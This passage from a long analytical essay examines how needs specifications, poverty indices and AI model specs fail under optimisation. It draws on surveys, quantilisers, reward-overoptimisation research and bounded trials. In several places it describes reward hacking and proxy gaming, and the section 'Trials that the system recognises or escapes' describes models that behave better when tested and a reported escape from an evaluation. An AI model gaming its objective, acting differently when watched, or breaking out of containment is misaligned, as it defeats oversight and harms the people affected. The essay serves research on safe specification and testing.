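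This is a fair defence of a statistic, but much of it fails once a machine optimises the index. A comparison between two countries may survive a change of weights because one country is worse off on most indicators, as in a random pair of households. But when an optimiser has to choose between preventing a child's death and replacing three wood stoves, the weights alone determine the choice. The comparison with the headcount does not help either, since Bourguignon and Fields showed that a planner who minimises the headcount exploits its odd trade-offs.

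The reply's best point is transparency. Because the weights were public, Ravallion could work out within weeks how much weight a child's death was given relative to other harms. For a score inside a neural network, he would have had to run experiments to find this out.

### Asking the public what people need

Researchers in Britain have repeatedly asked the public what counts as a need. Mack and Lansley's *Poor Britain* describes the 1983 Breadline Britain survey as the first attempt to find out what standard of living society as a whole considers unacceptable. Researchers repeated the survey in 1990, 1999 and 2012, and ran a separate one in Northern Ireland in 2002–03.

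In the first stage of the method, interviewers ask a sample of the public which items on a list (76 in 2012) are necessities. An item counts as a necessity if at least half the respondents say it is one. A second survey then asks households which necessities they lack and why. According to *The Impoverishment of the UK*, a report by the Poverty and Social Exclusion project (PSE UK), people count as deprived of an item only if they cannot afford it, so those who say they don't want it are excluded.

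Majority rule makes sense only if different groups roughly agree. Otherwise it imposes one group's opinion on another. Mack and Lansley's *Attitudes to necessities 1983-2012* reports strongly shared views across all groups and a core standard that has stayed the same over the years, which supports writing a single list. Beyond the core, views changed with new products such as computers, with customs, and with living standards.

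The share of respondents who thought that children need a week's holiday away from home each year fell from 70 per cent in 1999 to 52 per cent in 2012. Support for having a child's friends round for a snack once a fortnight fell from 59 to 49 per cent, below the 50 per cent needed to count as a necessity. The margin of error for the 49 per cent figure runs from 47 to 52 per cent, so the 2012 survey could not establish whether a majority still supported the item. A specification that copied the 50 per cent rule would drop it because of a shortfall that may be due to chance.

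Fahmy, in *Deprivation of necessities has become more widespread in Britain since 1999*, reports that the public's idea of a minimum standard became less generous between 1999 and 2012, while deprivation increased. He connects this with falling incomes after the 2008 financial crisis. It looks like the way deprived individuals adapt to having less, but across a whole country. An optimiser that took its thresholds from each new survey could meet them more easily after making everybody poorer.

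The surveys also have trouble with two of the edge cases. A majority may not think of items that only a few people need, such as a wheelchair ramp. Someone who has gone without holidays all her life may say she doesn't want one, and then she does not count as deprived. Voting on single items also doesn't settle the weights, because people who agree that a warm home and a telephone are both necessities may disagree about their relative importance.

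### Testing the rules that AI developers write

AI developers write their own specifications of how a chatbot should behave. These consist of principles in ordinary language, not a formula for human needs, but researchers have tested them with edge cases on a much larger scale than anyone has tested a poverty index.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that AI models express in conversation. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one example, a user asks for a guarantee without caveats that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs, which they will show to the board in 30 minutes. The models also wrote versions in which the user already leans strongly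 towards one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from four companies then answered the requests. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and kept the scenarios in which the models' scores varied most. They reasoned that if models trained on the same rules behave very differently in a scenario, the rules may be unclear about it.

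Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed document of its kind that was public at the time. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios drawn from | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole pool | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| those with high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
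| those with high disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column shows how often all five answers failed. If the rules are clear and consistent, at least one of five widely differing answers should be acceptable, so when all five fail, the rules may contradict each other. All five failed nearly five times as often in the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed as in the whole pool, even though every scenario in the pool involved a conflict between values. Selecting cases by disagreement therefore saves a great deal of effort.

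In one case, a rule to assume good intentions conflicted with rules about safety, so both helping and refusing broke a rule. Other cases showed that the rules were too coarse. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a firearm for self-defence, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges rated all the answers as equally compliant. A needs specification has many such ties, because it usually ignores differences above a threshold. These ties can matter a lot, because an optimiser will choose whichever tied outcome takes fewer resources.

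No humans judged compliance in this experiment, and the three AI judges often disagreed. One flagged 48.1 per cent of 5,000 answers as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36 per cent each. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous rules. One dispute was over whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution is factually accurate if everything in it is true.

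Their own readings can also be disputed. They count it as a failure that all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, because the Model Spec asks for perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. Someone who puts accuracy first could say the models were right to refuse.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

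People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so 80 per cent is respectable but leaves a lot of disagreement. Some of it may come from the model rather than the Model Spec, since OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret the same rules differently.

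A numerical specification mostly avoids this problem, because everyone who applies the formula to the same data gets the same score. But people still have to interpret each case before that, when they enter it as data. For example, someone has to decide whether a woman who sleeps on her sister's sofa, in a house with a sound roof, is adequately housed.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes the answers suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest. It reasoned in part that people who judge one conversation at a time may not consider effects on society, such as mass political persuasion. That may well be right, but OpenAI still decided which of the public's disagreements with the specification to treat as errors.

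### When the specification and people disagree

If a specification ranks one outcome higher and most people prefer the other, either the specification or the people may be wrong. Philosophers have a method for such conflicts, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. It starts with judgments about particular cases that people hold with some confidence, and general principles that would explain those judgments. Where a judgment and a principle conflict, people revise whichever seems less credible after reflection, and continue until the judgments and principles fit together.

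In the flooded river case, for example, a maximum risk of 1 per cent implied that a death should count as about 39. But the specification then ranks one death as worse than leaving 39 people with no grain at all. If people reject that too, they have to revise one of their judgments. They might accept a higher risk at the river, or decide that going without any grain is much worse than the formula assumes. They then have to check how the change affects other cases.

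The method works only if the judgments are reasonably stable. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order influenced all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This complicates reflective equilibrium, in which judgments and principles are supposed to correct each other, because both may depend on which case came first.

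A second experiment, in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), tested the effect of wording with a well-known scenario in which officials choose between a safe and a risky response to a deadly disease. People tend to prefer the safe option when the description counts lives saved and the risky one when it counts deaths, although the numbers are the same. Philosophers were just as susceptible to this effect as other academics, and making them wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce it. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that the order in which cases are presented influences philosophers' judgments.

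Such effects can change the numbers in a needs specification a great deal. Suppose people accept a 2 per cent risk when asked about the woman's chance of coming back with food, but 1 per cent when asked about her chance of drowning. A death should then count as about 20 under the first wording and 39 under the second.

The team can reduce the problem by varying the order and wording and checking which answers change. PSE UK's *Attitudes to necessities 2012 questionnaire* describes a similar test, in which half the sample sorted shuffled cards and the other half answered on a handheld device so that the British researchers could compare the two techniques. Varying the order and wording between respondents averages out some order effects, but it does not show which wording is right. If an answer changes with the wording, the team should treat it as weak evidence or record the range of answers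 instead of a single number.

People also disagree when everyone gets the same wording. Suppose a third of the village would accept a 5 per cent risk at the river and everyone else at most 0.1 per cent. A death should then count as about 8 by the first group's judgment and 390 by the second's. An average would represent nobody's view. Majority rule would pick 390, which may be unfair to the woman who has to cross, since she has the most at stake. But she may accept the risk only because she is desperate, and adaptation distorts this sort of judgment.

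*Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, a discussion of multidimensional poverty measures, raises the same question of whose values should count, and mentions poor people, taxpayers and experts. One option is to keep the whole range of values and let the optimiser act only when they all give the same answer. The optimiser would then let the woman cross only if the risk was at most 0.1 per cent. This would limit her risk of drowning but could leave her hungry for a long time.

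One way to settle such disputes with data, suggested in a comment published by the Center for Global Development, is to follow families for a generation, see which deprivations keep their children poor, and use the results as weights for the MPI. This could be useful for schooling or nutrition, but it would be a terrible way to weight child mortality, because the weight of a child's death would depend on how much it held back the surviving children.

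The team therefore has to use judgment, and it needs a policy for when people disagree with the specification. The case for correcting the specification is strong when people agree with each other, feel strongly, and give the same answer however the team words the question. It is stronger if nobody deliberately chose the specification's verdict. For example, probably no one decided that a second child's death should count for nothing. That verdict follows from using a yes-or-no indicator, which the surveys made convenient.

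There is a case for correcting the human judgment only when a specific mistake can be found in it. People may not know that a pregnant woman needs more food, or may have overlooked needs they do not share. They may have lowered their standards during a recession, or judged a single case without considering the effect of repeating the same choice a million times. Lapses of attention do not affect a formula, and its odd verdict will sometimes be right. In the grain example, someone may at first like the plan that halves the number of poor people, then change her mind when she learns that it gives the hungriest woman nothing.

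The team can check this by explaining the supposed mistake to the people who made the judgment and asking them again. If most of them change their minds, and still give the new answer a few weeks later when the question is worded differently, the specification can stay as it is. If they understand the explanation and hold to their view, the specification is probably wrong. The team should use the same procedure when people agree with the specification, or it will only re-examine the answers it dislikes.

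The check is weaker for people who have adapted to deprivation, because telling them that they have adapted may not change what they want. In these cases the team may have to rely on evidence of harm, such as poor health, and explain openly why it is overruling them.

A team that corrects the specification risks fitting it to the test cases and little else. Knox and colleagues found that all eight research groups that described how they designed their driving rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car behaved well. A reward tuned this way may fail in situations the designers never tried. A team that repairs a needs specification after each mismatch should therefore keep some cases back and look at them only when it thinks it has finished.

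## Trying the specification out under limited optimisation

In all the tests so far, people judge descriptions of outcomes, such as a plan on paper, a planner's prediction or a pair of cases in a questionnaire. The description may leave out whatever goes wrong. In a bounded trial, a system actually optimises the specification, with deliberately limited search, resources, time or scope, and people watch what happens to those it affects.

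A trial is safe only if the optimisation is weak, but the team wants to know what strong optimisation would do. The team therefore has to measure optimisation pressure and needs some reason to think that results at one level will hold at the next.

### Measures of optimisation pressure

Most measures start from a baseline policy, which gives the probability of each decision if nobody optimised anything. For the village, this might be how a council has shared out grain in the past. Researchers usually measure the distance from the baseline as a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

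$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

*π₀(x)* is the probability that the baseline chooses option *x*, and *π(x)* is the probability that the optimiser does. If the council helps the poorest villager in 30 per cent of months and the optimiser always helps her, the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. If the optimiser always does something that the council would do once in a thousand months, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

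Best-of-*n* sampling applies a known amount of optimisation pressure. The system draws *n* options from the baseline and keeps the highest-scoring one. The divergence from the baseline is then ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 nats for *n* = 10 and 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000. The true figure is lower if there are so few options that the system often draws the same one twice.

KL divergence works well for comparing different strengths of one method, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn against using it to compare different methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In their experiments, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) needed a much larger divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement. A policy can drift far from the baseline in directions that don't affect the score, and a very small, well-targeted change can matter a great deal.

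A team can also limit the time, the budget or the region. These limits are easier to explain to the villagers, but each can hide a different kind of harm. A three-month trial may end before an AI companion has weakened a woman's friendships. A small budget may rule out harmful plans that a larger one would make attractive. A regional limit lets the optimiser push problems across the border. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so moves congestion onto local streets. In the village, the optimiser could improve the score by persuading the poorest woman to move to a neighbouring village.

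### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits optimisation pressure by how it chooses. It ranks the baseline's options by score, takes the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how likely the baseline was to choose it. When *q* is 1 it copies the baseline, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary optimiser.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the idea. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes her main result. The expected cost of relying on a quantiliser is at most 1/*q* times the expected cost of relying on the baseline. The proof takes one line. A quantiliser never chooses an option more than 1/*q* times as often as the baseline does, so for any cost *c(x)* that is never negative,

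$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,c(x)$$

where *Q(x)* is the probability that the quantiliser chooses *x*. The cost can be anything, including harms that nobody thought to put in the specification. If the council's ordinary decisions would kill someone in one month out of a thousand, a quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 would kill someone in at most one month out of a hundred.

That may still be too often, and the bound gets worse when decisions build on one another. Suppose a disaster requires three separate bad decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance under the baseline. The baseline causes it once in a million, but a quantiliser that makes each decision with *q* at 0.1 could cause it once in a thousand. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

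Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also requires the specification to err only by missing harms, and so overrating outcomes. If it can miss benefits of any size too, the guarantee no longer holds. The council's average decision might be harmless only because great unmeasured good from some decisions offsets great unmeasured harm from others, and the quantiliser might choose mostly from the harmful ones.

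Carey tried quantilisers in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the full optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilisers did better on the true goal than the full optimiser in all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation of human demonstrations in two tasks, one of which was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. In the hopping task, only the quantiliser with *q* at 0.01 was substantially better than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is therefore generous.

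### A protocol

However the team limits the pressure, four rules make the trial more informative:

1. Before each step, the team writes down the score it expects, how it expects people to fare, and what kinds of decision it expects the system to make.
2. Somebody independent measures how people actually fare, using information that the specification doesn't contain and the optimiser doesn't receive.
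3. The team raises the pressure in small steps and relaxes one limit at a time.
4. The team decides in advance what will end the trial, and gives the power to end it to someone who gains nothing from a good score.

Written predictions matter because almost any result looks reasonable afterwards. A score that rises much faster than expected should worry the team as much as one that falls, since the system may have found a way to raise it without better meeting people's needs.

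For the village, the independent measure could be how many people are alive, what they weigh and how often they are ill, along with the same figures for a similar village that the system doesn't manage. If the team later adds body weight to the specification, it has to find a new independent measure.

The steps matter because a specification that works well at one nat of optimisation has been tested only at that level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs validation "under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide".

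A stopping rule might end the trial if the score rises for two steps in a row while the villagers' health doesn't improve. A useful addition, suggested by Pan and colleagues, is to keep a trusted policy of moderate quality and raise an alarm when the system's behaviour departs from it in suspicious ways. But a stopping rule usually takes effect after the first harm, so a trial suits faults that people can survive in their early stages.

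### The village under rising pressure

Suppose the team tests the original P₂, the average squared shortfall, which falls when a poor villager dies. The score is 1 − P₂, so higher is better. The system has three policies: do nothing, give the budget of 30 units to the poorest villager, or let her die and leave the budget unspent.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser by how it responds to its power, *k*. At zero power it changes nothing, more power never lowers the expected score, and unlimited power puts all the probability on the highest scores. Their standard example, the Boltzmann optimiser, uses the formula from the feeding attempts with *k* in place of 1/*β*, so each policy's probability is proportional to

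$$\text{prior} \times e^{k \times \text{score}}$$

where the prior is how often the council would choose the policy.

| | Do nothing | Aid the poorest | Let the poorest die | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.812 | 0.890 | 0.925 | | |
| Prior (*k* = 0) | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.835 | 0 |
| *k* = 10 | 51.6% | 48.1% | 0.2% | 0.850 | 0.07 |
| *k* = 50 | 4.4% | 93.8% | 1.8% | 0.887 | 1.0 |
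| *k* = 200 | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.918 | 5.2 |

As *k* increases to 50 in the trial, the average score rises and the poorest villager gets help in 94 per cent of runs, up from 30 per cent. At *k* = 200, the average score is even higher, but she dies in 79 per cent of runs.

A hundred runs at *k* = 10 would have an 80 per cent chance of showing no deaths. At *k* = 50 the chance is still 16 per cent. The team would need about 1,300 runs at *k* = 10 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one death, which is more runs than any village would agree to.

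The warning sign is that the fatal policy's share roughly doubles relative to the helpful one's whenever *k* rises by 20. The fatal policy overtakes at about *k* = 163, and the helpful policy stays ahead until then only because it starts 299 times as likely. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example with three answers to a prompt. The worst answer makes up 2 per cent of what the system normally produces, and its reward is 0.64, slightly above the best answer's 0.62. In the system's normal output, higher reward still tends to go with higher quality, because the worst answer is so rare.

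The team can find the fault without waiting for a death. The optimiser gives the fatal policy the highest score at every value of *k*, including 10, so if the team records the system's highest-ranked options as well as the one it chose, the fatal policy appears at the top of the list before the first run. In a real system the list would be enormous, but the team could still read the first few hundred entries.

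The village also illustrates Gao and colleagues' warning about comparing methods. The Boltzmann optimiser at *k* = 50, best-of-10 sampling, and a quantiliser at *q* = 0.3 all have a KL divergence between 1.0 and 1.2 nats. The poorest villager dies in 1.8 per cent of runs with the Boltzmann optimiser, 1.0 per cent with best-of-10 sampling and 0.3 per cent with the quantiliser. If the team runs the trial with one method and deploys another, matching the KL divergence doesn't guarantee the same risk.

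### From weak pressure to strong

The most encouraging evidence that weak pressure can predict strong pressure comes from Gao and colleagues. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model, a program that scores answers according to what people tend to prefer, to stand in for people. Smaller models learned from its judgments and served as proxies. As a language model optimised a proxy harder, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling it followed the curve

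$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

*R* is the gain in the gold score, *α* sets how fast the gain rises at first, and *β* sets how fast it then falls. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. By this formula, a system at four times the KL divergence where the gain peaks does no better than one that was never optimised.

Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested its advance predictions in an experiment up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that they were accurate. They could do this because they could read the gold score at any time. In a trial with real people, the independent measure has to replace the gold score, and it will be slower and noisier.

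*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits them too. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that more optimisation doesn't always lower true performance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, is therefore too sweeping when it argues that optimisation systematically pushes a system towards whatever its evaluator can't see.

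Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much pressure a given amount of data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons that people have made between pairs of answers and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Pressure beyond about ln *M* brings no further gain and risks a loss. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more nats. They tested the dependence on data with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people, and the formula fitted the peak scores closely. The plain logarithm of *M* fitted almost as well in several settings, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns.

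These results are probably optimistic for a needs specification. The proxies in the experiments go wrong partly because they were trained on too few comparisons, and more comparisons help. But collecting more answers to a questionnaire about grain would not correct a specification that leaves out medical care.

Pan and colleagues found that extrapolation can fail altogether. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings and increased the agents' abilities, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. With five of the nine rewards, more able agents did worse on the true goal, and with four of those five the change was abrupt. In one setting, the system controlled a car joining a busy highway and was rewarded for the cars' average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones left it and its passengers stopped on the ramp, because then the cars already on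 the highway didn't have to slow down. This change would have been hard to predict from the trend among the smaller networks.

These agents were small by present standards. The faults in the other four rewards also did no such damage. In an Atari game, for example, more able agents earned a higher true score when rewarded for surviving without shooting. Still, the change was abrupt in four of the nine cases, which is too often for a team to rely on a smooth curve.

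The two sets of results can be reconciled, because best-of-*n* sampling selects more strictly among answers that the language model already gives, whereas a larger network can make an agent capable of something new. In the village, a team can calculate from the table how raising *k* changes the shares, but giving the system a key to the grain store adds a column to the table. A team should therefore start a new trial at low optimisation pressure whenever the system gains a new ability, even if the old trial went well.

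### When a small divergence isn't safe

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a specification can go badly wrong even at very low KL divergence from the baseline policy. They write the proxy score as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed, roughly, if enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. With a heavy-tailed error, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy scores while staying almost identical to the baseline and doing people no more good.

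Suppose the specification counts all the grain in the village ledger, with no threshold, and a clerk mistakenly records an extra billion units once in a billion runs. A system that makes this mistake once in a million runs adds about 1,000 units to the average recorded total, more than twice what the village holds, without giving the villagers any more to eat. The divergence is only about 0.000006 nats, so a monitor that tracked only divergence would not detect the problem.

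Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. Relaxing the limit on divergence then lets the true value grow without bound, provided it has no upper limit. In the two open reward models they examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. In one model, using the best trick they could find in 1 per cent of answers would have added about 13 nats of divergence for a negligible gain in reward. But they doubt that real errors are independent of the true value, and they expect that future rewards could have heavy tails.

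Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents this failure. The threshold in a needs specification provides a bound, since a villager with a billion units counts the same as one with 100. But the bound doesn't prevent the other failures. In the village trial, the score can never exceed 1, and the fatal policy still gets the highest score.

It also matters whether the team measures divergence in the system's actions or in the situations those actions bring about. *Correlated Proxies* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, found that limiting divergence in actions can fail, and proposed limiting divergence in situations instead. One missed delivery in a year is a small change in the system's actions but a large change in the situation of the woman waiting for it. Changing the measure doesn't remove the heavy-tail problem, which Kwa and colleagues say applies to both.

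### How much pressure is best

Some intermediate amount of optimisation may make use of the specification without being dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of this and call it Goldilocks' law. Their baseline is the best anyone could do without knowing either the environment or what people really value. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable optimiser with an imperfect objective does much worse than this baseline, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about people's values. A suitably limited optimiser can beat the baseline.

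In one of their examples, a system that manages the electricity grid gets a better score when there are fewer outages. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts a line down, so a very capable system relaxes the safety limits. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A system too weak to get its changes accepted would do little harm.

The law is weaker than its name suggests. It holds that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy optimised at some level of pressure will improve on the starting point. This may not be true of the proxy the team wrote, and the law gives no method for finding the right pressure.

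In the village, the right pressure depends on how bad a death is. If, as before, people would accept at most a 1 per cent risk of death for the extra grain, one death outweighs 99 successful deliveries, and the best value of *k* is about 12. Above about 22, the villagers would be better off with the council. A team that looked only at how often the poorest villager got help would choose *k* = 65, where she gets it in 95 per cent of runs and dies in 3 per cent.

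Limited optimisation also protects people only if the system's baseline behaviour is sound. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates how different methods of optimisation affect a system with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs, stronger selection raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. A more restricted method, which can only adjust the conditions under which the system produces its output, ends with a true reward of 0.60. But when the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the restricted method can lower the true reward to 0.04 while the proxy score is 0.87. If the council has always neglected one family, a system that stays close to the council's habits will neglect that family too.

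### Latrines in India

Governments have long run something like bounded trials by adopting needs indicators as targets. India's large-scale toilet construction shows what can happen when a state pursues a target like the MPI's sanitation indicator.

Thomas Clasen, Sophie Boisson and colleagues published a randomised trial of India's Total Sanitation Campaign in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2014. It covered 100 villages in Odisha. The share of households with a latrine rose from 9 to 63 per cent in the villages that received the campaign, and from 8 to 12 per cent in the others. Among children under five, 8.8 per cent in the campaign villages had had diarrhoea in the previous week, compared with 9.1 per cent in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Worm infections and child growth didn't improve either.

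This trial followed much of the protocol, with a comparison group and a measure of people's health, which wasn't part of the target. Without the health data, the campaign would have looked like a clear success. The trial doesn't establish what went wrong. Many households had latrines that were unfinished or that they didn't use, which suggests the indicator was at fault. But sanitation may also protect children only once nearly everyone in a village uses it, in which case the campaign was pursuing the right goal and stopped too early.

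A much larger push, the Swachh Bharat Mission, began in 2014 and aimed to end open defecation within five years. *Revisiting Open Defecation*, by Aashish Gupta, Nazar Khalid and colleagues, reports on households in four northern states surveyed in 2014 and again in 2018. Latrine ownership rose from 37 to 71 per cent, and open defecation fell from about 70 to 44 per cent of people. But people who owned a latrine were no more likely to use it than before, and about 23 per cent of them still went outside.

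They also found that officials often relied on coercion, including threats to withhold public benefits. A count of latrines doesn't measure this, and neither would the MPI, but it would count against economic security and autonomy on Gough's list.

Both campaigns were mild tests, because officials have some idea of what a latrine is for, they run out of money and energy, and many would refuse a plainly absurd instruction. A stronger optimiser with the same target would look for the cheapest structure that a surveyor would record as an improved toilet.

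### Trials that the system recognises or escapes

A capable AI system may recognise a trial and behave better in it than it would afterwards. The team can make the trial resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, but the better the system is at telling the two apart, the weaker good behaviour in the trial is as evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

The limits may also fail. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into the computer systems of real organisations outside the test. A team should therefore try to find ways around its own limits before the trial, and choose a place where the villagers could cope if the limits still failed.

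## What passing the tests can and cannot prove

Suppose a specification for the village has passed every test so far. The list of needs looks complete, the computer search found no perverse optimum, people agreed with the verdicts, and nobody came to harm in the trial. One clear failure would have proved the specification wrong. The absence of failures is harder to interpret, because each test covered only some of the situations the specification will have to score.

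### What a clean run of random cases shows

In the simplest test, the team draws *n* situations at random and people find nothing wrong with any of the specification's verdicts. If the specification fails in a share *p* of all situations, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 clean cases show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the specification fails in at most 0.1 per cent of situations. A specification with a higher failure rate would have passed less than 5 per cent of the time. This is a statement about the test, and it doesn't mean that the specification has a 95 per cent chance of being that good.

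Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, prove a statistical guarantee for requirements that take several cases to check, such as "pregnant villagers get enough food". Each requirement has its own permitted failure rate, and the tester draws both the requirements and the cases at random. Suppose the team wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.1 per cent of requirements exceed their permitted rate by more than ten percentage points. By their formula, the team must test 5,992 requirements on 35 cases each, about 210,000 cases in total, and every requirement must pass.

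These guarantees hold only if the team fixes the specification before the test. Suppose it tries twenty versions that each fail in 0.1 per cent of situations, and tests each version on 3,000 new cases. The chance that at least one version passes every case is about 64 per cent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore require new, independent tests whenever somebody has used the results to change or choose what they are testing.

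The guarantees also cover only the population the cases came from. If nobody has written a requirement about medical care, the tester can't sample one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully express what people intend.

### Why an optimiser finds the errors

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent applies to situations drawn at random, but an optimiser searches for the ones that score highest. In the village trial, letting the poorest villager die made up 0.1 per cent of the council's options and scored highest. A system that picks an option at random chooses it once in a thousand times. A system that draws 1,000 options at random and keeps the highest-scoring one chooses it 63 per cent of the time, and one that draws 10,000 almost always does.

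*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a paper on training with human feedback, gives a general form of this argument. It bounds a reward model's error after optimisation in terms of the model's error on the kind of data it learned from and an amplification factor, which grows as the optimised system moves towards situations that were rare in those data. A random test estimates only the first of these. The bound also requires that the optimised system does only things that could have appeared in the data, and a system with a new ability may break that condition at once.

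Agreement with people's rankings can be just as misleading. Suppose a specification ranks 200 outcomes exactly as people do, except that it puts the worst one at the top. It misranks only 199 of the 19,900 pairs, so it agrees with people 99 per cent of the time, but a strong optimiser would choose the worst outcome. Another specification could have the same level of agreement but misrank 199 pairs of middling outcomes, and the optimiser would then choose the best outcome.

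The two specifications have the same error but different regret, which is the true value lost by optimising the specification instead of what people actually value. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found, in experiments with language models, that systems optimising reward models of similar accuracy ended up with quite different regrets. Accuracy tended to predict regret less well when the prompts in the accuracy test differed from those the system later answered. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that the answers can differ too, because benchmarks usually contain answers from other systems and not from the one being trained.

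These errors can have ordinary causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model that learns, correctly, that people tend to prefer longer answers. The system it trains then writes needlessly long ones, which score well but help the user less.

One partial remedy is to keep collecting judgments about the outcomes the optimiser currently favours. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to examples that the current system is likely to produce. This clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But the method reuses old judgments, so it can't correct an error that no old example contains. A team with a needs specification would do better to ask people for new judgments, and to ask again whenever the optimisation pressure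 rises.

A system can also score well on average and still fail disastrously in a rare situation. If the river floods in one month out of a thousand, a system that handles every other month perfectly has an average loss of at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if everyone drowns in the flood. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a similar point about training, that a system may still be pursuing the wrong goal if it is nearly optimal on average, but not if it is nearly optimal even in its worst situation. A team should therefore report the largest loss it found as well as the average, although the loss could be larger in situations it didn't examine.

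### How a catastrophic specification can pass

Cross and colleagues ask what a much better test could rule out. They imagine researchers who know exactly how often a proxy disagrees with true human value across all states of the world, and reject any that disagrees too often.

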